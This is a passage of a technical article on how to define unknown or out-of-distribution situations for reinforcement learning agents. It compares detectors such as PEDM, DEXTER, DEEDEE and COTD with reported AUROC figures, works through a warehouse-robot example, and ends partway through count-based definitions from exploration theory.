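# Defining unknown situations for reinforcement learning agents, and what each definition means for safety

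## Reinforcement learning agents and situations they were not trained for

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have trained agents this way to handle objects with robot hands, steer stratospheric balloons and regulate blood glucose. They often train an agent in a simulator or a controlled space, then deploy it somewhere that only partly resembles the training environment.

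A reinforcement learning agent computes an action for every input, and the standard algorithms give it no way to report that an input is unfamiliar instead. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, call this failing silently, meaning that the agent keeps producing actions with no sign of uncertainty about the input.

The usual remedy is a separate monitor that raises an alarm. Building one requires deciding what should trigger the alarm, and researchers have not agreed on that. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) identifies at least four candidates in earlier work: randomness in the environment, corrupted observations, states the agent had rarely encountered, and changes in the environment itself. According to the paper, methods that measure uncertainty about future reward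 miss perturbations, and methods that check how the environment responds to actions miss unfamiliar states.

An "unknown situation" is one that falls outside what the agent learned, but which situations those are depends on the definition used. The more common term in the literature is out-of-distribution (OOD), which describes input that does not come from the process that produced the training data. Input from that process is called in-distribution.

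### The agent's task as a Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states. "Markov" means the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future.

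A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the set-up that Haider and colleagues assume, training continues until both reward and safety reach an acceptable level. The engineers then freeze the policy and deploy it. A frozen policy learns nothing more, so a situation that confuses it on Monday will confuse it again on Tuesday.

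In the model, the agent observes a "state" that contains everything relevant, but real sensors leave things out. A robot may have no sensor for the friction of the floor, for example. While friction stays constant, the robot can adapt to it through experience without measuring it. Once friction changes, two situations that call for different actions can produce the same input, and the task is then called partially observable.

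### How actions produce later inputs

How often does a policy reach a given state and take a given action there? The visitation distribution answers this. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define its discounted form as

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\right],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ (counting from 0) and takes action $a$ there, if it starts from the given starting distribution and follows $\pi$ throughout. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the values add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step of a run carries a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081. Adding up over actions gives the visitation distribution over states alone. Many papers say "occupancy measure" for the same thing, and *Optimal Transport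 Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes it as a policy's "footprint". In practice people often just count: the share of logged steps that fall in a state is a rough estimate of it, without the discount.

The formula depends on the policy and, through the transition probabilities, on the environment, so a change in either can change the result. Suppose a worn wheel pulls a robot slightly to the left. The policy responds to each small displacement with an action, each action leads to a further state, and after fifty steps those actions may have led the robot into an aisle it never entered during training.

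Image classifiers have no such loop. Their test images come from outside, and a mistake on one image has no effect on the next. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, draw this contrast and build their test suite for detectors around it. They add sensor faults to recordings of normal runs after the fact, but they inject faults in the actions or the dynamics into a live simulation, because where the agent goes depends on how the policy and the fault interact. (Even the recordings are a simplification. A policy that received corrupted readings in real time would choose different actions, and the rest of the run would change too.)

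The dependence on the policy also makes "the training data" ambiguous. An agent's policy changes throughout training, so a complete log mixes visits made under many policies. For their detectors, Haider and colleagues instead recorded 100 new episodes after freezing the finished policy. A place that the agent often entered early in training but later learned to avoid will appear often in a complete log and hardly at all in such a recording. A definition of unknown situations therefore has to specify which log it refers to.

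### Why the image classifier's definition does not carry over

Image classification already has a definition of an unknown input. A classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and a picture of something not on the list is unknown, such as a bicycle for a program that learned only cats and dogs. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) gives the formal version, in which each data point is a pair $(x, y)$ of input and label. A shift is sensory if the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels does not, as when the same cats and dogs are photographed with a night-time camera. If the distribution of labels changes, the shift is semantic. In the strict sense, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means detecting semantic shifts when the training data has several classes.

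Reinforcement learning data has no label $y$. A logged step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and none of these can serve as a label. The action is what the agent did, which may have been wrong. The reward is a score for that action and doesn't identify a better one, and it is usually unavailable after deployment. The next state is the most promising substitute, since one can predict it and then check the prediction, as some definitions of the unknown do. But a correct prediction shows only that the environment behaved as it did in training, not whether the agent chose well.

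Without labels, there is no list of classes to test an input against, and it is also hard to tell afterwards whether the agent was unable to handle a situation. Several actions may be acceptable in one state, and the effects of a bad one may appear only many steps later. Haider and colleagues add that a whole sequence of inputs can matter, whereas a classifier would consider a single input. In their safety engineering review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) write that OOD in reinforcement learning concerns the agent's interactions with its environment, while in other kinds of machine learning it concerns data.

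One response is to make the definition very broad. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) calls a deployment condition OOD when any component of the agent-environment loop differs from the training set-up. This works in a benchmark, where the experimenter introduces the change and knows when it began. Outside a benchmark the definition is too broad, because every real building differs from its simulation in some component. Haider and colleagues want a monitor to raise no alarm when the environment changes only slightly and the policy can still do its task. A definition that meets this requirement must specify which differences count, and the classifier's definition does not help to identify them.

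### Uncertainty, scores and alarms

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data reduces it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. Suppose a door jams on one approach in ten. After 3 approaches, there is a 73% chance that the agent has never seen a jam, and it has little basis for estimating the rate. After 400 approaches, it can estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. It still cannot tell whether the door will jam next time, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

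A detector scores each step and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. In the notation of Mittag and colleagues, the alarm at step $t$ is 1 if $S_t \geq h$ and 0 otherwise, where $S_t$ is the score and $h$ is the threshold. They allow the score to use information only up to the state that follows the step, because an alarm that needed the rest of the run would come too late. Some detectors instead score similarity to training and raise an alarm when the score is too low.

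The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unknown case scores above a randomly chosen known one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three known steps score 1, 2 and 4 and two unknown steps score 3 and 5, the unknown step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83. The calculation needs no threshold, but it does need a definition of "unknown", because somebody must first sort the steps into known and unknown.

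### From operating domain to fallback

Haider and colleagues propose a procedure for anyone who wants to deploy an agent with a detector of this kind. It has five steps:

1. State the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system has to work.
2. Work out how unknowns could arise in this task and this environment.
3. Specify a detector aimed at those kinds of unknown.
4. Set the threshold, more permissive or more restrictive as the application demands.
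5. Choose a fallback policy, which takes control after an alarm.

Safety engineers call the operating domain the operational design domain and define it by explicit bounds, such as a maximum wind speed or level of rain. Hodge and colleagues show why these bounds cannot fully define the unknown, using the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but appears in only a handful of training images, so the system may never have learned it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign with adequate training images because of the way its developers tuned the training. Written bounds can exclude the Chinese sign but don't address the other two cases.

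Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Nobody can list the specific events, since an event on the list would no longer be unknown. The aim is instead to understand the forms that unfamiliarity could take. Haider and colleagues found no earlier account of how to do this, and offer seven notions of similarity between situations as a start. The result of this step limits every later one. For example, a detector that compares single states cannot detect a change that appears only in how one state follows another, even with a better threshold.

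The fallback comes last, but it deserves careful thought because the right choice depends on the agent. Doing nothing is sensible for a robot arm over a table, but it could make a drone in the air crash.

Haider and colleagues tie the steps to three questions that a safety case (the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe) would have to cover. The first is whether the engineers understand the context in which unknown situations can occur, which depends on the first two steps. The second is whether there is convincing evidence that the detector can find such situations, which depends on the detector and on the understanding behind it. The third is whether the threshold and the fallback together reduce failures, which they won't if the fallback is useless, even with an excellent detector.

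The five-step procedure is a proposal, illustrated with a single simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a box and moves it. This example shows that the choice of definition affects how good a detector appears, but it does not prove that a system built with the procedure will be safe. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the sections below follow the same order.

### A warehouse robot and five events

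An invented example will serve as a test for each definition. A delivery robot carries parcels across a warehouse floor that its designers have divided into cells. It receives its position and a camera image of the floor ahead. The training log records all 10,000 steps of training, including early mistakes. The engineers then freeze the policy and deploy the robot, which encounters five events.

| Event | What the training log holds | What happens at deployment |
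|---|---|---|
| A | 400 visits to a floor cell | Someone has repainted the cell in a colour the robot has never seen. The paint is harmless. |
| B | 3 visits to a ramp | The robot comes to the ramp. |
| C | 400 visits to a floor cell, without a slip | The cell is wet, but it looks the same to the camera. |
| D | 500 visits to the edge of the loading dock, with a penalty each time | The robot comes to the edge. |
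| E | Many visits to every place on the route | Parcels must now go to a different bay. |

Visits to the cell in A make up 4% of the log, visits to the ramp 0.03%, visits to the cell in C 4% and visits to the dock edge 5%.

Whether each of these events is unknown is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. Haider and colleagues point out that an agent will not necessarily make a harmful decision in an unknown situation. Familiar situations can still be dangerous.

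## Deciding what can be unknown: states, transitions or whole environments

Haider and colleagues give three reasons why a situation can be unknown to an agent. The environment may have changed after training, as when someone wets the warehouse floor. The agent may have explored too little, so that parts of an unchanged environment, such as the ramp with its 3 visits, are still new to it. Or the agent may have encountered the situation often and still not learned it, for example because its neural network was too small or because later training overwrote earlier learning.

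Engineers could discover poor exploration and poor learning before deployment by looking for them in the training environment. They cannot discover later changes this way, and Haider and colleagues study only such changes. Poor learning also makes it harder to define the unknown from the training log. The log contains 500 visits to the dock edge whether or not the policy learned to stop there, so a count of visits cannot show that the policy failed to learn.

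### From a strict definition to seven kinds of similarity

The strictest definition treats everything the agent did not meet in training as unknown. It can apply to single states, to transitions (a state, an action and the next state) or to entire episodes. Haider and colleagues find it appealing for safety, because engineers already know from training how the agent behaves in every situation that counts as known. But it allows no generalisation. If a robot's position sensor measures to the millimetre, almost every reading will be new and so count as unknown.

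The guarantee also depends on the environment being deterministic and the agent observing its full state, which Haider and colleagues state as assumptions at the start. Event C, the wet cell, breaks the assumption about observation, because the robot can still slip when it repeats a logged input and action.

To let the agent generalise, a definition has to accept situations that resemble the training data, and so it needs a measure of resemblance. Haider and colleagues offer seven. The simplest compares single states $s$ and $s'$ by distance:

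$$\text{sim}(s,s') = -\|s-s'\|_p, \qquad \|s-s'\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |s_i-s'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=2$ this is the negative of the straight-line distance, so closer states count as more similar. It does not depend on the action, the order of events or what happened next.

A comparison of trajectories adds up the distances step by step. If $\tau_t$ is the state and action at step $t$ of a run, then

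$$\text{sim}(\tau,\tau') = -\sum_t d(\tau_t,\tau'_t).$$

This takes order into account but ignores shape. Suppose the training runs follow the centre line of an aisle for 10 steps, and we compare only positions. A run parallel to the line, 1 metre to the side, has a total distance of 10 metres. A run that swerves half a metre left and right at alternate steps has a total of 5 metres, so it counts as more similar to training, although the swerving should be more worrying. The step-by-step pairing also penalises delay. If a robot waits at a door and then drives its usual route, it counts as out of place at every later step.

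The notion of process compares the MDP $\mathcal{M}$ that generated the training data with the one the agent faces now, $\mathcal{M}'$. Haider and colleagues give three versions, here with one sign corrected:

$$\text{sim}(\mathcal{M},s') = p(s' \mid \mu_{\mathcal{M}}, \Sigma_{\mathcal{M}})$$

$$\text{sim}(\mathcal{M},\mathcal{M}') = -D_{KL}(\mathcal{M}\,\|\,\mathcal{M}')$$

$$\text{sim}(\mathcal{M},\mathcal{M}') = -d\big(f_\theta(s'_t,a'_t),\, s'_{t+1}\big)$$

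The top line fits a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu_{\mathcal{M}}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{\mathcal{M}}$, to the training states and evaluates its density at a new state. The order of states in a run does not affect their scores. The middle line uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another, and it requires enough deployment data to estimate the second distribution. In the bottom line, $f_\theta$ is a neural network trained to predict the next state, and similarity is high when the prediction is close, even if the state itself is unfamiliar.

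The middle line adds a minus sign that the paper omits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart, so it must be negated to measure similarity. The paper's labelling rule is also reversed, because it labels a step in-distribution if its similarity is *below* the threshold. With a threshold of −1, steps at distances 0.1 and 5 have similarities of −0.1 and −5, so the printed rule would accept the distant step and flag the near one. The correct rule is in-distribution if $\text{sim} \geq \vartheta$, where $\vartheta$ is the threshold, and out-of-distribution otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) had used the "below" version correctly, because its score was an error and low errors are normal. The later paper may have carried that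 version over.

The other four notions come without a ready-made formula for similarity:

- **Context** puts the properties that can vary, such as friction, into a variable $c$. Each value of $c$ gives an MDP with the same states and actions but its own transitions, rewards and starting distribution. A slippery floor is then a new value of $c$ in the same warehouse. Anything the designers left out of $c$ goes unnoticed.
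- **Semantics** compares what inputs mean. A repainted floor cell is still a floor cell, whatever its pixel values. Haider and colleagues know of no universal method for measuring this.
- **Value** treats two states as similar if the agent can expect similar future reward from them. It ignores how the agent would earn that reward, so two states that call for opposite turns can count as alike.
- **Task** compares goals. A robot arm that throws boxes passes through quite different states from one that picks them up, in the same environment. Event E, the new delivery bay, is a change of this kind.

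Haider and colleagues compared the first three notions in a robot-arm simulation, building one detector on each: distance to the nearest recorded state, a recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead, and a model that predicts one step. When the box started near the edge of the table, the AUROC was 0.83 for state distance, 0.73 for the recurrent network and 0.77 for one-step prediction. State distance would be expected to beat one-step prediction here, since the box was in an unusual place but still moved in the usual way. With a box 20 times heavier, the figures were 0.76, 0.77 and 0.78. Haider and colleagues attribute this reversal to the changed dynamics, but one-step prediction's lead of 0.02 over state distance is weak support for that explanation.

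### Two ways to divide the unknown

Two groups have proposed broader categories, and they divide the subject differently. Nasvytis and colleagues start from what a disturbance does to the MDP. A sensory anomaly changes the agent's observations and leaves the dynamics of the environment alone, as dust on a camera lens does. A semantic anomaly changes the transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, as a change in gravity does. ("Semantic" has little to do with meaning here. In image classification it refers to labels, and in Haider and colleagues' list of similarities it refers to concepts, so the word now has three uses in a small literature.)

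Prashant and colleagues distinguish state-based from environment-based OOD execution. Execution is state-based when the agent reaches a state it met too rarely in training, and environment-based when the transition function differs from the one in training. Applied to the warehouse, the two divisions give different results:

| Event | Sensory or semantic? | State-based or environment-based? |
|---|---|---|
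| A: repainted cell | Sensory | State-based |
| B: ramp | Neither | State-based |
| C: wet cell | Semantic | Environment-based |
| D: dock edge | Neither | Neither |
| E: new bay | Neither | Neither |

The ramp shows the main difference. The robot has almost no experience there, but a scheme that sorts changes has no category for the ramp because nothing about it has changed since training. The split between sensory and semantic anomalies is useful, though, because it separates a faulty camera from a slippery floor, which an engineer would repair in different ways. Prashant and colleagues put corrupted inputs and changed physics in the same group.

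Event E fits neither scheme because the robot still moves as before. Prashant and colleagues mention changed rewards when they describe environment-based execution, but in their formal treatment they assume that each state's reward stays the same, which is not true when the delivery bay moves.

The state-based category also has a stranger member. Prashant and colleagues include states where the outcome is highly random, even if the agent knows the odds well. A door that opened on half of all approaches, at random, would stay in the category after a million approaches. Their formal condition for an unknown transition from $s_1$ to $s_2$ has the same property:

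$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mathbb{E}_{T_t(s \mid s_1,\Pi(s_1))}[s] \neq s_2\right) > \delta.$$

Here $T_t$ is the transition function the agent experienced in training, $\Pi(s_1)$ is the action its policy chooses, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. A transition is unknown if the probability that the next state differs from the expected one exceeds $\delta$. With continuous states the two will almost never be exactly equal, so in practice a detector has to measure how far apart they are. For categorical states, Prashant and colleagues replace the expected state with the most frequent one. For the door that jams on one approach in ten, the outcome differs from the most frequent one with probability 0.1. The door is therefore unknown on every approach if $\delta$ is 0.05 and never unknown if $\delta$ is 0.2, although the agent's knowledge of the door is the same in both cases. The condition measures unpredictability,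 which is only sometimes a sign of unfamiliarity.

### When value uncertainty and transition likelihood conflict

Prashant and colleagues defend their condition by comparing it with a rival, which flags states where the agent is uncertain about value (the discounted future reward it can expect). Each criterion either flags a transition or passes it, so there are four combinations:

| Uncertainty about value | Likelihood of the transition under training | Prashant and colleagues' ruling |
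|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Unknown |
| High | High | Known |
| Low | Low | Unknown |
| Low | High | Known |

Prashant and colleagues label the ruling "ground truth", but it matches the likelihood column in every row, so the table cannot be evidence that likelihood is the better criterion. The case for likelihood depends on their arguments about the two combinations in which the criteria conflict.

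Take a likely transition with an uncertain value. Prashant and colleagues reason from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that follow it:

$$V(s_t) = \max_{a_t}\Big[R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma \sum_{s_{t+1}} V(s_{t+1})\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

They conclude that the uncertainty can only feasibly come from an unknown transition later on, whose effect passes back to the present step. Uncertainty does pass back in this way. Suppose the robot is sure to reach the ramp and the rewards on the way are certain. If estimates of the ramp's value have a standard deviation of 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, estimates for the cell before the ramp have a standard deviation of 9, and those for the cell before that have one of 8.1.

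"Only" is too strong, though, because the equation also contains the reward $R$, and an agent can know exactly where it will land without knowing what reward it will receive there. The value network may also have learned badly. Even where the argument holds, the ruling has a drawback for safety. One cell before the ramp, the transition is ordinary but the uncertainty about value is already high. An alarm there would leave time to stop, but the likelihood criterion raises none until the robot is on the ramp.

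The opposite conflict occurs when a transition is unlikely but the state's value seems certain. Prashant and colleagues explain this as either an environment that is very random at this point or one that has changed in a way that an uncertainty estimate from training cannot reveal. They classify the transition as unknown in both cases. This is convincing when the environment has changed, as in event C, where the robot is sure of the cell's value and then slips. It is much less convincing when the environment is merely random, because a jam at the familiar door is unlikely but comes from the same process as the training data, which makes it in-distribution in the ordinary sense.

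### Predicting the next state

The transition criterion calls a situation unknown if the next state differs from what the training environment would have produced. A detector for it learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, then scores the error. The best-known example is PEDM, the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model, which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

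1. Run the frozen policy in the training environment for 50 episodes, and set 5 of them aside.
2. Train five neural networks on the other 45 episodes. Each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random resample of the data. Given a state and an action, a network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every component of the next state.
3. During deployment, draw 200 possible next states from each network's output at every step, which makes 1,000 in all.
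4. Compute the mean squared difference between each of these and the actual next state.
5. Take the smallest of the 1,000 errors as the score, and raise an alarm if it reaches a threshold set on the 5 reserved episodes.

For each component of the state, training minimises

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(s_{t+1}-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A network can reduce the second term by predicting a large variance, but this increases the first term, so predicting a large variance lowers their sum only where outcomes actually vary.

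PEDM allows for randomness by taking the smallest error, so one good prediction is enough for a step to pass. Suppose the door jams one time in ten, and the robot moves 1 metre when it opens and 0 metres when it jams. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A jam lies three standard deviations below the mean. Out of 1,000 samples, about one will fall at least that low, so a jam gets a small error and will usually pass. But a robot that stops halfway through the door also passes, even though this never happened in training. A single Gaussian that covers both outcomes also covers the distances between them, so many samples lie near 0.5 metres.

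Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated control tasks by altering the physics or the actions partway through an episode. For severe disturbances, the average AUROC was 0.96 on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 0.93 on HalfCheetah (a running robot), 0.85 on Pusher and 0.90 on Reacher (both robot arms). For disturbances of about 1%, it was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to guessing. They consider this tolerable because the policy's reward barely changed. On CartPole, however, even the severe disturbances reduced the reward by only 2% because the policy corrected for them, so the near-perfect score there means many alarms about a change that the agent could handle.

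They also tried the variance of the predictions as a score, without comparing the predictions to the actual outcome. This gave 0.49 on CartPole and 0.48 on Reacher. They conjecture that the networks often make the same wrong prediction with the same small variance, so the mistake can be detected only by comparing the prediction with the outcome.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2023) also models the transition function of the training environment, and reports preliminary tests in the driving simulator CARLA. All such detectors share an ambiguity that Mittag and colleagues point out. A large error may mean that the transition is abnormal, or that the network is too small, several outcomes are normal at that point, or the effect of the action is hard to learn. Poor learning, one of the three causes of the unknown,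 can therefore affect the monitor as well as the agent.

### Changes spread over several steps

Dust on a camera lens distorts every reading in a similar way for as long as it stays there. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that tests with independent noise at each step miss this kind of fault, as does one-step prediction. To isolate the effect, they built an environment where the state is constant and each observation is a single number of pure noise. At a random moment in each episode, the noise becomes correlated in time but keeps the same magnitude. Each value then depends on the previous one or, in another version, on the value two steps back.

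PEDM scored an AUROC of 0.51 with one-step correlation and 0.50 with two-step correlation, which is no better than guessing. This is probably because a network can't predict independent noise from earlier steps, so it learns to output the same distribution at every step. If the correlated noise has the same overall spread, so do the prediction errors, and no threshold on them can separate the period with correlated noise from the one with independent noise.

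With two-step correlation, the problem is in the definition as well as the detector. The odd-numbered values form one series and the even-numbered values another, independent of the first. The current value still gives no information about the next, so every one-step transition has the same probability as in training, and under a definition based on one-step transitions, the environment has not changed.

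DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations), the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, scored 0.89 and 0.83 in the same test. It predicts nothing. Instead it describes short stretches of time:

1. Cut the training recordings into windows of 10 steps.
2. For each component of the state, compute several hundred statistics of each window, such as its median, its number of peaks and its correlation with itself at various delays.
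3. Train an isolation forest on the statistics of each component. An isolation forest splits the data at random values again and again, and a point that ends up alone after few splits counts as anomalous.
4. During deployment, compute the same statistics for the last 10 states and average the anomaly scores over all components.

Nasvytis and colleagues tested ten abrupt, severe disturbances, five on CartPole and five on Reacher, and PEDM outperformed DEXTER on nine. With strong random noise on the CartPole actions, PEDM scored 0.98 and DEXTER 0.55. The exception was a changed body mass on Reacher, where DEXTER scored 0.73 and PEDM 0.56. The researchers suggest combining the two detectors.

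One pattern in their results deserves suspicion. In nine of the ten pairs, DEXTER scored *higher* on the minor version of a disturbance than on the severe one. A detector that responds to the disturbance should do the opposite. Mittag and colleagues describe an effect that could be responsible. Scores often drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong, and the disturbed steps always come after the undisturbed ones, so the drift alone can raise the AUROC. Nobody has shown that this explains DEXTER's figures. The pure-noise test is less exposed to it, because a constant state gives an episode no early or late phase. (When Mittag and colleagues later compared disturbed steps with the same steps of undisturbed runs, on other faults, PEDM averaged 0.917 and DEXTER 0.905.)

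DEXTER's hundreds of statistics may be unnecessary. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep the windows and the isolation forests but use only two numbers per window and component. One is the mean. The other measures how close the last value $x_w$ is to the earlier values $x_i$ in the window:

$$k = c \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right),$$

where $w$ is the length of the window and $c$ and $\sigma$ are scaling constants. Training took about 2 seconds, against 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

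In twelve tests with time-correlated noise on the observations, DEEDEE beat DEXTER in six, tied in one and lost in five. In twelve more with the noise on the state itself, it beat DEXTER in ten. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE also beat PEDM in all twelve observation tests, but their table has PEDM ahead, 0.87 to 0.82, on Reacher with strong noise and one-step correlation. PEDM also kept its lead on four of the five severe disturbances of Reacher, scoring 0.95 or more on each, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72.

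Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why two statistics that do not measure correlation can detect correlated noise. Part of the reason may be that averaging cancels out much less of the noise when it is correlated. The mean of 10 independent values has only 32% of the spread of a single value. If each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous one, the mean has 92% of the spread, so window means that were unusual in training become common.

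### Rarely visited states and changed physics

Prashant and colleagues wanted one detector for both of their categories. Their CVAE-based OOD Transition Detector (COTD) uses conditional variational autoencoders (CVAEs). An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. A conditional autoencoder also receives a label, in this case the previous state.

1. Run the trained policy in the training environment. For each step from $s_1$ to $s_2$, train five of these networks, each with different starting weights, to compress and rebuild $s_2$ given $s_1$.
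2. Run the policy for more steps in the same environment, and sort all the reconstruction errors by size.
3. During deployment, compute the five errors for each new transition.
4. Raise an alarm if all five reach a threshold taken from the sorted list, a method known as conformal calibration.

The networks should reconstruct frequent transitions well and rare ones badly. The reconstruction error would then be high for unfamiliar states as well as for changed dynamics, which Prashant and colleagues claim as an advantage over PEDM.

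Their tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, show that a detector can work well on one category and fail on the other. UBOOD, which scores a state by the agent's own uncertainty, had an AUROC of 0.877 on rarely visited states. When they changed the robot's physical parameters, UBOOD's AUROC fell to 0.376, which means it tended to score normal steps above disturbed ones. COTD had AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.860 in the same two tests, and PEDM had an AUROC of 0.853 on the changed physics.

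UBOOD scored between 0.583 and 0.669 on changed physics in the other three environments, so Ant is the extreme case. Prashant and colleagues also caution against judging a detector outside its intended purpose, and UBOOD is meant to find unfamiliar states. The comparison is therefore unfair to UBOOD as a ranking of detectors, but it is rather good evidence that measuring whether a state is familiar differs from measuring whether the physics is unchanged.

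The figures for rare states don't show whether rarity or randomness raised COTD's error, because Prashant and colleagues compared frequently visited states with predictable outcomes against rarely visited states with highly random outcomes. The comparison also leaves out all the states in between.

The distinction matters because, as Mittag and colleagues describe, an agent may enter unfamiliar states while each transition remains perfectly predictable. COTD can detect this only as long as its networks reconstruct rare transitions badly, so its signal weakens as they generalise better. Mittag and colleagues added a separate score for unusual combinations of state and action to their own transition detector and found no gain on average. But their main test consisted of noisy, missing or shifted readings and a stuck actuator. None of these takes an agent somewhere unfamiliar while its sensors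 and actuators work normally, so that case remains largely untested.

The ramp in event B is an example of this gap. If a network that learned on flat floor predicts motion on the ramp correctly, the transition criterion raises no alarm. If it predicts badly, the alarm comes only after the robot has started to climb. Whether the repainted cell in event A raises an alarm depends on what the network predicts. A new colour causes an error in the predicted camera image but not in the predicted position. The dock edge and the new bay, events D and E, cause no error.

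### The wet floor

Event C is the kind of change the transition criterion is meant for, and a short calculation shows when the alarm can come. Let $q$ be the chance of a slip on one visit to the cell. Before training, treat every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After 400 visits without a slip, the plausibility of each value is proportional to $(1-q)^{400}$, and the predicted chance of a slip on the next visit is the average of $q$ under that distribution:

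$$P(\text{slip}) = \frac{\int_0^1 q\,(1-q)^{400}\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{400}\,dq} = \frac{0+1}{400+2} = \frac{1}{402} \approx 0.25\%.$$

This is a reasonable estimate for the dry floor. The camera image is the same when the floor is wet, so the estimate stays at 1/402 even if the true chance is now one in two. More training on the dry floor would increase this error, because the estimate would fall to 1/4,002 after 4,000 visits.

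If the score is the negative logarithm of the probability of what happened, a visit without a slip scores 0.0025 and a slip scores 6.0. The high score makes a slip easy to detect, but only after it has happened. That may be soon enough if a wheel spins briefly at low speed, because the robot has a chance to stop before the next cell. A robot carrying a tall load may already have dropped it.

Changing the threshold will not raise the alarm earlier, because nothing in the robot's input differs until the wheel loses its grip. Adding a moisture sensor would change what the robot observes, making the wet cell a state with no visits in the log. A criterion for single states could then raise the alarm before the robot drives onto the cell.

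## Defining the unknown by novelty: counts and distance

Under the novelty criterion, a situation is unknown if the agent has encountered it too few times or if it is too far from everything the agent has encountered. The most precise versions of this definition come from exploration theory, which is about how an agent should gather experience during training.

### Known after enough visits

E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), an algorithm from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), learns a model of an MDP while acting in it. It treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there at least $m$ times. In *R-max* (2002), Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a simpler algorithm of the same name that labels each state-action pair separately, marking it as unknown at the start and as known after $m$ trials. For a robot in a given cell, driving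 straight can then be known while turning is still unknown.

The number $m$ depends on how accurate the agent's model has to be. Suppose the agent estimates the probability of an outcome by its frequency over $m$ trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10 trials put the estimate within 0.43 of the true probability with 95% confidence. Getting within 0.1 takes 185 trials and within 0.05 takes 738, because halving the error requires four times as many trials.

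An agent that plans many steps ahead needs much smaller errors, because they accumulate along the way. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that if every transition probability in the model is within $\varepsilon/(NTR_{\max})$ of its true value, the model predicts the average reward of any policy over $T$ steps to within $\varepsilon$. Here $N$ is the number of states and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. Combined with a bound on sampling error, this gives

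$$m = \max\left(\left\lceil\left(\frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{3}\right\rceil,\ \left\lceil -6\ln^3\frac{\delta}{6Nk^2}\right\rceil\right) + 1,$$

where $k$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the algorithm fails. (By the inequality they derive it from, the second term should have an 8 in place of the 6, but the first term is normally far larger.) Kearns and Singh require errors of order $(\varepsilon/NTG)^2$, where $G$ is the largest possible return over $T$ steps. Since the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the error, their $m$ grows with the fourth power of $NTG/\varepsilon$.

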